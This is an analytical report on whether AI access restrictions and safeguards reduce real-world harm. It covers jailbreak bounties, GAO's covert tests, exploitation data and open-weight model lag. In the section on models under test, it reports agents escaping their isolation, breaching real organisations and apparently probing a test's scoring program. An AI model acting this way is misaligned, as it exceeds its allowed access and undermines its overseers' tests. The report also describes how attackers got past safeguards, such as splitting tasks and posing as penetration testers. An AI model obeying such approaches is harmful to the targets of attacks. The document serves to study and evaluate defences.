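If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate and need 330 hours on average, they have only about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. After a thousand hours without a success in the bounty, we can therefore be fairly confident that the average for those testers is above 330 hours. Ten people working full time would put in 330 hours in just over four days. The average could be far higher, but the bounty alone does not show that the safeguards would hold up against a well-funded team.

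Assuming a steady rate also favours Anthropic, because a few specialists may learn more in a day than many casual testers do in a month. The UK institute, whose staff test frontier models for the British government, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. On 30 June, however, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5. The institute's result is still a better guide than the bounty's total to what skilled attackers might manage.

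This is why expert effort is a more useful measure than a pass-or-fail result. If the same team tested each new model under the same rules and recorded how long it needed, others could see whether safeguards were becoming harder to defeat. Anthropic, which does not claim that Fable 5 is unbreakable, aims to make any remaining universal jailbreak take so much time and effort that it can detect and stop the attacker before anyone uses the method widely.

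### When a bypass gives an attacker nothing new

Bypassing a safeguard matters only if it gives access to something dangerous. Soon after Fable 5 launched, a researcher claimed to have bypassed its protections. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and said that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

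Amazon's researchers did find a method that worked, and their report led the government to suspend Fable 5 in June. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the demonstration produced it, including Anthropic's much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from two other developers.

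This was the right test to run because it used other available models as the baseline. It found that, for these tasks, the bypass gave attackers no capability they didn't already have. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, since it wanted to put the model back on sale. Anthropic said that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's account of the centre's view.

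Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, to score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond tools that are already widely available?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone else discover or obtain it?

Amazon's method would score low on the first question, whatever its score on the others. A common scale like this would make reports of broken safeguards much easier to compare, but outsiders would need to check the scores companies gave their own models.

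Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. This is a good fix for a known vulnerability, but the figure doesn't measure how well the safeguards would work against techniques nobody has reported yet. The company acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

Test results for safeguards also go out of date, because developers keep changing the safeguards. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. The company said it had verified that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but gave no before-and-after figures for those requests. In September, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity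 for Fable 5.1, partly because it had decided to let users search for software flaws, though not build exploits. These changes may be sensible, but a robustness score from June may not apply to the product people used in the autumn.

### The US government's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested safeguards without telling the developers. It published a 61-page report on 18 November 2026. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026) gives the report's title as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*.

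GAO used survey and web-traffic data to select four popular platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk (2026). They tested each platform once, in spring 2026. The published report omits which platform produced which result and how the investigators got past the protections.

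*US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that safeguards triggered on all four platforms, refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators still obtained usable information from every platform in less than 12 hours of testing each. After consulting experts, doing their own research and visiting sites, they concluded that the plans were "largely viable". The plans contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a date on which no event was taking place.

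Four successes in four attempts show that the safeguards on these products did not reliably stop determined investigators. In an earlier overview, GAO likewise said that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

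Four successful attempts are too few to estimate how often such attempts succeed. If the true success rate were 50%, four successes in a row would still happen one time in 16. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. We also can't infer from "less than 12 hours" how long an ordinary person would need, because the time depends on the topic and the user's experience.

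The larger weakness is that GAO had no comparison group, so its tests show that the safeguards failed but not how much the failure would have helped an attacker. Anthropic asked whether the tests showed any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. OpenAI complained that the report did not always distinguish what ChatGPT had contributed. GAO said its methodology covered this and maintained that ChatGPT had supplied information that someone could use in an attack.

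GAO's findings on detection were also discouraging. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Suspending an account after the user has obtained the information can prevent further misuse, but the user still has that information. Two companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

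The companies replied that they had improved their products since the spring. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and said that it generally got more refusals and safer answers, but GAO did not verify this. The comparison also favours the newer model, because a real attacker would change a refused request, as GAO's investigators presumably would have done. Fable 5 came out in June, so the tests of Claude probably involved an earlier model without Fable 5's new classifiers. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quoted Anthropic's request for enough detail to reproduce the results, which would allow a fairer test of the company's later safeguards.

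### From the cost of an attack to the number of attacks

Hong's controlled trial had no safeguards, and GAO's tests of safeguards had no comparison group. A better trial would give three groups the same tasks: one with the internet alone, one with the unrestricted model, and one with the public version, whose safeguards they could try to get round. The difference in performance between the first two groups would show the uplift, and comparing the second and third would show how much of that uplift the safeguards prevented.

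Such a trial would be expensive. At the completion rates Hong and colleagues observed, it would need hundreds of people in each group. The researchers would have to use harmless stand-in tasks, as Hong's team did, and the developer would have to make its classifiers treat those tasks as dangerous. Even so, it would be far more practical than waiting years for enough real attacks to compare.

The result would measure how much harder the restriction makes an attack. Suppose that defeating a safeguard takes an expert 40 hours at $200 an hour, which adds $8,000 to the cost of the attack. That will probably deter someone who hoped to make $5,000, but not a gang that expects $500,000. If the expert shares the method with 99 other attackers before the developer blocks it, the average cost falls to $80. Nobody will pay the $8,000 if a weaker model without safeguards is good enough.

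Tests can measure the 40 hours and compare the weaker model with the restricted one, but they cannot measure how many people wanted to carry out the attack, how much each stood to gain, or how many gave up when the model refused. Without those numbers, we cannot work out how many attacks the restriction prevented, even with a very accurate estimate of the added effort.

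## Attacks and misuse observed in the world

The numbers missing from controlled tests have to come from real attacks. Software flaws have the best public records, because several organisations list the ones attackers have used. These lists are a sensible place to look for any reduction in harm from restricting models that find flaws.

### Exploited flaws in the first half of 2026

VulnCheck, which audited Anthropic's ledger, keeps one such list. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of flaws published in CVE, the main public catalogue, grew by 45%. Newly exploited flaws therefore fell from about 1.8% of the number published (implied by the growth rates) to 1.4%. The peak was 2.7%, in the second half of 2023.

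The percentage fell only because the number of published flaws grew so much. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in The Indian Express's *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026). If attackers keep using about 500 flaws every half-year while AI tools double the number that defenders publish, the percentage will halve without making anyone safer. Even the count of 495 is a crude measure of harm, because a flaw used against one company counts as much as one used against a million websites.

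The evidence on speed is mixed. The median time from publication to first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But the share of flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%, and the number they used within 31 days stayed at roughly 200, much as in the two previous years. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the breakdown:

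| Time from publication to first known exploitation | Flaws | Share of the 495 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

About 30% of these flaws had been public for over a year, so attackers did not need a model to discover them, though one might have helped them write the exploits. The median can also fall because fewer old flaws are added to the list, even if attackers are no faster.

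None of these trends shows whether a restriction worked. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing began in April, and that OpenAI's Daybreak and Microsoft's flaw-finding system MDASH followed in May, so the programmes covered less than half of the period. Exploitation often comes months after publication, so much of their effect, good or bad, would appear only in later figures. The trends also lack a comparison group, because attackers everywhere faced the same restrictions.

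The list also depends on who is looking for attacks. Seventy-nine sources were each the first to report at least one of the 495 flaws, and one of them, Patchstack, was first to report 70. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the flaws against vulnerable machines that it runs as decoys, but CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had added only 12 of those to its list. A researcher who relied on CISA's list could easily see a different trend.

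Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, and he concluded that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely than others to attract attacks. The overall figure of 1.4% is slightly too high for a fair comparison, because the 495 flaws include many old ones, while CyberScoop dates the AI-found flaws to the first half of 2026. Without flaws more than a year old, the overall figure drops to about 1%. Attackers may therefore have used AI-found flaws slightly more often than average, but 14 cases are too few to tell (the 95% interval is about 0.7% to 2.2%).

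More importantly, the 1.3% figure covers only flaws that somebody found with AI and published, so it does not measure how often attackers use AI. If a criminal used a model to exploit a flaw that had been found without AI, the case would not count towards the 14.

### What the 629 patches may have prevented

These rates allow a rough estimate of how many flaws Glasswing's repairs kept attackers from exploiting. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported. If attackers would otherwise have exploited 1.3% of them, the repairs protected about eight (629 × 0.013 ≈ 8).

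However, the 1.3% is the share of flaws that attackers used when defenders had found and published them. The estimate should use the share attackers would have used if no defender had found them, which could be much lower or much higher.

The number could be lower than eight because attackers often learn about a flaw from its publication. Only 23% of the flaws on VulnCheck's list had known attacks by the day they became public, and applying that share to the eight leaves about two. Glasswing's own record is too short to show which figure is right. Garrity found that attackers had used one of the 126 published flaws he traced to the project. That would imply five flaws avoided, but a single case is consistent with anything from almost none to about 27.

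The true figure could be higher because the 1.3% comes from a period when, as far as anyone knows, few attackers had a model like Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Cyber later produced Linux exploits for about $1,280 each, and at that price attackers might use far more of the flaws they find. The 629 patches also exclude flaws that partners fixed in their own products, such as the 271 in Firefox, and VulnCheck cannot list attacks that nobody noticed.

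| Assumption about the 629 flaws | Exploited flaws avoided |
|---|---|
| Attackers would have used 1.3% | 8 |
| The same, but only those they would have used before publication | 2 |
| Attackers with an equally good model would have used 10% | 63 |
| The same, but defenders would have fixed half of the flaws anyway | 31 |

The figures of 10% and one half are invented, and nobody has good evidence for either. All four results estimate the value of giving defenders the model, not of withholding it from everyone else.

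### "Black October"

Eight flaws in obscure programs might matter very little, while one in the right place could expose much of the internet. In October 2026, researchers disclosed several candidates for the second kind within a week. Sundararajan, in *Black October*, traces the name to security workers who were alarmed by how close together the incidents came. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* followed five of them to see what attackers did next:

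| Affected product | Fix or containment | Known attacks about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| PHP, a programming language for websites | 21 October | Many attempts; attackers took control of 24 firewalls |
| Brotli, a tool for decompressing data | 21 October | CISA reported exploitation; few public details |
| Plex, a home media server | Early August | Attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and other malicious software; no total |
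| GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code | 21 October | None reported for the most severe flaw |
| Weak keys at the certificate company eMudhra | 17 October | None confirmed |

Two flaws in PHP, which about 70% of websites use, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. The flaws, soon named PHP2Shell, are the most useful case for judging restrictions because there is a fairly complete record of how defenders found them and how long they had to respond.

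The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had known about the underlying problem since 2024, but its developers had found neither a way to exploit it nor a satisfactory fix. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, an engineer recalls that he reported two faults in the same part of PHP that year, one of them as a simple crash.

The security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, at the foundation's request. Calif identified an exploitable flaw on 11 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). OpenAI said that the model was GPT-5.6 Sol and that another security company, Wiz, had independently found both flaws. Wiz used its own models, according to Sundararajan.

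Sol was already on general sale with safeguards. But Calif worked through Patch the Planet, which gave open-source projects access to "otherwise-gated" models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). Because OpenAI had not withheld Sol itself, the relevant restriction here is mainly the model's safeguards.

In the ten weeks between the discovery and the fix, defenders made major changes to PHP's engine and prepared protections with companies such as Cloudflare. They planned to publish on 22 October, but details leaked on the 20th, so the maintainers released the fix a day early. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) urged everyone who runs PHP to update immediately.

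The secrecy was already failing before the leak. On 17 October, Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy machines and could not explain how the attacker had obtained the details so early. Somebody may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found the flaw independently. Independent discovery is plausible because, according to Tolmo, three teams turned the same flaw into a working attack within six weeks. This also suggests that capable searchers sometimes find the same flaws, which makes early repairs more valuable.

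Attempted attacks rose to tens of thousands within 45 minutes of disclosure and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to Cloudflare figures in CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026). Confirmed break-ins were much rarer. The best-documented campaign combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including two that belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The investigators found signs that the attacker had used AI-assisted tools, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

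Defending against the flaws also caused disruption. Some organisations took their sites offline as a precaution, which interrupted government services in countries including the United Kingdom, Finland and Japan, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026). An attack on unpatched sites could have been far more disruptive.

### Did the head start help?

Restricting access probably made people safer in the case of PHP. If attackers had found the flaws first, websites would have faced working exploits with no patch available. Instead, the fix arrived within about a day of the leak, and Wiz saw the number of vulnerable machines on the internet fall by about 67% in a week.

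Wiz's independent discovery suggests that other groups with good models could have found the flaws too. This weakens the objection from Tom's Hardware that people might never have exploited the flaws without AI, so that finding them created the danger. OpenAI argues that attackers will eventually get good models too, and it calls the period before they do the "Defender's Window".

The head start was too short for some organisations. Nearly half of those affected still had at least one vulnerable machine a week after the release. At the time of disclosure, 73% of PHP installations ran versions without active support, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). But developers issued minimal fixes for some of those versions. Even organisations that updated quickly had to update again in November, when PHP patched seven more critical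 flaws, including one that an earlier fix for PHP2Shell had only partly closed (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

Plex is a clearer example of an early fix that many users did not install in time. The company released it in early August, more than two months before a researcher publicly described the flaws. Attackers were exploiting the flaws about a day after that description appeared. Many people run Plex on home machines and rarely update it, so giving the developers more time would not have protected these users.

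Defenders may get shorter head starts in future. OpenAI expects discoveries of this kind to increase sharply in the coming months. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) adds that defenders may run out of time if widely available AI tools are only slightly behind the models finding the flaws.

### Did restrictions limit the attacks?

PHP2Shell was difficult to use because attacks depended on how each server was set up and usually had to be rebuilt for the next one. Restrictions might have helped by keeping the best models away from attackers who lacked the skill to rebuild the attacks themselves.

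In a small test of this idea, described in *php2shell*, the security company Hacktron gave five models a working attack and asked each to adapt it to a different, isolated server. Two frontier models succeeded within hours, while three open-weight models failed despite running for much longer. If most attackers have only open-weight models, this gap could help explain the small number of confirmed break-ins.

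The test is encouraging for supporters of restriction, but it covered one main target, with one reported result per model. Skilled attackers can also adapt an exploit by hand, and some may have found ways to use a frontier model. Hacktron also suggests that break-ins were few because stolen data is often hard to sell and hackers risk prison. If so, there might have been few break-ins even with unrestricted models.

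A public experiment also suggests that the attack was hard to carry out. Pavur (2026, *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*) put the key to $500 of bitcoin on a vulnerable server and invited people to steal it. Tens of thousands tried over about 26 hours, and only one extracted the key. Pavur concluded that relatively unskilled people with AI could "not yet" exploit this kind of flaw.

Pavur's setup made success harder than it should have been. Hacktron reports that for roughly the first ten hours the site served a page that never reached the vulnerable code, and that later the crowd of contestants kept crashing the server. Contestants could also use any model they had access to, so we can't tell from their failure whether safeguards stopped them or the task was too hard. A better test would give some contestants an unrestricted model, others only open-weight models, and each person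 a separate server.

### Lambert's reconsideration

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the parameters of Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought risk would accelerate gradually rather than jump suddenly. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that he thought had reached Mythos's level. More than a month after its release, he saw little public sign of a major change.

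In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this argument but admits to being nervous about it. He is no longer sure "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gives more credit to the safety researchers who predicted a period of instability. He still thinks some people exaggerated, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

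The October incidents give Lambert's view some support. They were serious and costly, but the publicly confirmed harm fell far short of a general collapse of computer security. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research organisation Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from a Firefox user's computer, but a real attacker would still have needed to get people to visit the site.

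His comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos is weaker. GLM-5.3 failed Hacktron's test and Mythos passed it, although the Mythos version tested was newer than April's. Glasswing partners had also been repairing software for months by the time GLM-5.3 came out. The lack of a disaster could mean that an open release in April would have been safe, or that the partners had already fixed many of the flaws attackers would have used. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by running GLM-5.3 on the April and September versions of the same programs and counting the flaws it can exploit in each.

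### Developers' reports of misuse

Lists of exploited flaws rarely show whether an attacker used AI, but AI developers can sometimes see this in their logs. Anthropic published the best-known example in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases.

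The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless and claiming to be testing a client's defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, though it made mistakes, such as reporting that it had obtained login details that did not work. Over about ten days, the company investigated, banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

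The case is good evidence that safeguards on a public model can fail against a capable group. It is also some evidence that a developer can detect such misuse, which it could not have done if the group had used an open-weight model. But the report does not establish how many of the break-ins the group could have achieved without Claude, or what it did after losing access.

This is why a count of banned accounts is only an output measure. One person may also have opened many of the accounts. A developer could get closer to measuring outcomes by working with the targets and other AI companies to find out whether the intrusions stopped and whether the group moved to another company's models. For the 2025 campaign, it would be useful to know how many organisations the group broke into after the bans and how much it stole from them.

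### Attacks by models under test

Access restrictions don't prevent a model from causing harm while its developer is testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

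Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models was Mythos 5, which only partners could use, and a malicious software package it created ran on 15 systems. Restricting customer access could not have prevented the breaches, because no customer was involved. Anthropic would have needed better isolation between its test machines and the internet, or monitoring that stopped the agents sooner.

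These incidents also make it harder to judge release policies by the total number of AI attacks. If a developer withholds a dangerous model but keeps testing it in a poorly isolated environment, attacks may rise even if no outsider gets access. Incident records therefore need to include both the model and who was running it.

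## Comparisons where access changed or differed

Attack records are easier to interpret when access to a model changes overnight. The attackers and the software they target stay much the same, so if attacks rise or fall sharply that week, the change in access is a likely cause. Researchers can also compare two similar products that have different rules at the same time. Nobody assigns access at random in these cases, but they are the closest thing to an experiment on AI restrictions so far.

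These comparisons can still mislead. Companies and governments often restrict a product just after something has gone badly wrong, and a better week usually follows an unusually bad one even without a restriction. Safeguards may change on the same day as access, which makes their effects hard to separate. People who lose one product can also switch to another or try to regain access, as Italians did during the ChatGPT ban.

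The delay caused by a restriction is easier to measure than its effect on harm. The dates when other models matched a restricted one show roughly how long attackers had to wait for a substitute.

### How long Mythos stayed ahead

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run many models through the same simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, so their results can be compared. The simulation, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

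When it announced Mythos, Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. About three weeks later, on 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar skills, having finished the same attack in two of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos on a range of smaller hacking exercises. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the attack in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six of ten.

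Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. A model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as three successes versus six would still occur more than a third of the time. We can conclude only that OpenAI had a model in the same class by the end of April.

This ended Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but defenders may still have been ahead of attackers. OpenAI had put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave versions with fewer restrictions only to vetted defenders. An attacker would have had to defeat those safeguards to use the ability that AISI had measured. Attackers can use the full capabilities of an open-weight model, so the release of a comparable one is a much better date for the end of the defenders' head start.

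| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Time since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 (AISI's first result) | The public, with safeguards | 3 weeks |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards | 9 weeks |
| 27 July (planned) | Kimi K3 | Anyone who downloads it | 16 weeks |
| By 17 September | GLM-5.3 | Anyone who downloads it | 23 weeks at most |

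Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Four publicly released closed models had already finished it by then. Measured by first success, open-weight models were less than four months behind Mythos. But Kimi K3 completed only 17 steps on average, about the same as Opus 4.6, a model from February, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5.

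Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running commands of its own choosing on the target, which the most capable models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

A success rate of one in ten might still be enough for someone attacking a real company. If that is the true rate, seven attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. However, a failed attempt on a real network may alert somebody, and The Last Ones has no active defenders. AISI also deliberately left a route through it open.

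### Estimates of the open-weight lag

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a broader estimate AISI published in July, compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

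AISI calls this lag "preparation time" for defenders, and cautions that it may not hold for later models. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Open-weight developers might take longer to match a large jump. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

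A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model four months behind the leader can reliably complete tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind, about a third as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by a wide margin.

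The lower cost of open-weight models partly makes up for their lag. AISI paid about $85 for one full-length attempt at The Last Ones with Opus 4.6. It estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the other open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. But more attempts help only if the model can succeed, and DeepSeek did worse on this simulation than a mid-range Claude model seven months older.

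GLM-5.3 is the strongest candidate for an open-weight equivalent of Mythos. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against the protected Claude models. They believe Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start of about five months.

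Epoch AI's figures suggest that GLM-5.3 did not fully match Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was out by mid-September, so it had caught up with the closed models of mid-March at the latest, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings could be right, because Fasano and colleagues concentrated on building exploits, while Epoch's index combines several tests. For AI ability in general, Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months since January 2026.

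Scores on these tests can also overstate a model's ability if it has seen the code before. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memory of the original code had helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined.

If a model remembers a line that differs from the one in the test, the difference reveals the flaw. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so it isn't clear whether the cheating makes the lag look too short or too long.

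A reasonable estimate is therefore that attackers had to wait four to seven months for an unrestricted model of similar ability. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched open-source flaws in September, roughly the total for that part of the programme when attackers could first download GLM-5.3. The figure excludes repairs that partners made to their own software.

### What Anthropic's four-month delay bought

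Amodei says Anthropic had models of Mythos's class in February but did not offer one to the general public until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

Outside defenders had a head start for only part of the four months. Project Glasswing began on 7 April, so its first partners had about nine weeks with the model before Fable 5 came out. Fable 5's release in June did not give attackers Mythos's full abilities, because its safeguards blocked most of its advantage in hacking. The delay and the safeguards together kept those abilities from most attackers until an open-weight model caught up.

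We can't credit the delay itself without knowing whether Anthropic could have built equally good safeguards sooner. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. A shorter delay might have been enough if the extra staff had started earlier, although they may have depended on earlier work by others.

The release of GLM-5.3 also suddenly changed access, this time by expanding it. Lambert treats the warnings about open-weight models as a falsifiable prediction. But the October disclosures, many of which came from defenders using other models, made a simple comparison of attacks before and after the release much harder to interpret.

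If safeguards push criminals towards open-weight models, those models should also appear in reports of crime. So far most documented criminal use has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Criminals may find closed models good enough even with safeguards. But most of these reports come from the developers of closed models, so the record might look much the same even if many criminals had already switched to open-weight ones.

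Each new closed model gives those with access to it another head start. In December, AISI reported on a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no route left open on purpose. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

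OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September. If open-weight developers again take four to seven months to catch up, anyone will be able to download a similarly capable model between January and April 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Few of the open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard have dealt with theirs nearly that quickly.

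### When restricted models got out

Some restrictions ended because somebody broke them. Stable Diffusion's parameters leaked in 2022, 12 days after the hosted release. The leak is limited evidence about the effect of restrictions, because Stability AI published the parameters the same month and the leak brought open access forward by days at most.

In February 2023, Meta offered the parameters of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the parameters on the internet forum 4chan. Within weeks, hobbyists were running a small version on ordinary laptops and training their own variants. Meta could not recall the copies. In July, it published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, including most businesses.

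In June 2023 two US senators warned Meta that criminals could use the leaked model for spam, fraud and malware. Their concern was reasonable, but the warning doesn't show how many such crimes occurred. LLaMA was weaker than the best models OpenAI already offered to the public, so a fraudster who wanted a convincing email could probably get one elsewhere. The leak is much better evidence of how long such a restriction lasts than of how much harm it prevents.

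Giving a model's parameters to a large group is a fragile form of restriction, because one leak ends it permanently and the chance of a leak rises quickly with the size of the group. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 people receive a copy and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%.

News organisations have also reported unauthorised access to Mythos. Anthropic hosts the model, so it can cut off intruders who have used it but not copied it. Meta could not do that once people had the files. Unauthorised use still shortens the head start, and the harm depends on who got in and for how long. A criminal group with access for a month could do far more damage than a few curious people with access for a day.

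### Open and hosted image generators

Image generators are the nearest example of similar products with different access rules. Anyone can download an open model such as Stable Diffusion and remove its filters, while companies such as OpenAI keep their image models on their own servers and refuse many requests.

In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove online child sexual abuse material, reported on a dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 illegal under UK law. Offenders favoured open models, which they could run offline with little risk of detection.

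This pattern is fairly good evidence that restrictions on hosted services kept some offenders off them. Offenders would have less reason to install and adapt an open model if a website gave them the same images on request. They might still prefer their own computers for privacy, but partly because use of hosted services can be monitored.

This forum provides poor evidence that the restrictions reduced the total number of images, because the offenders on it had found a substitute. To estimate the reduction, researchers would need to know how many people tried a hosted service, were refused and gave up, and those people do not post on the forum.

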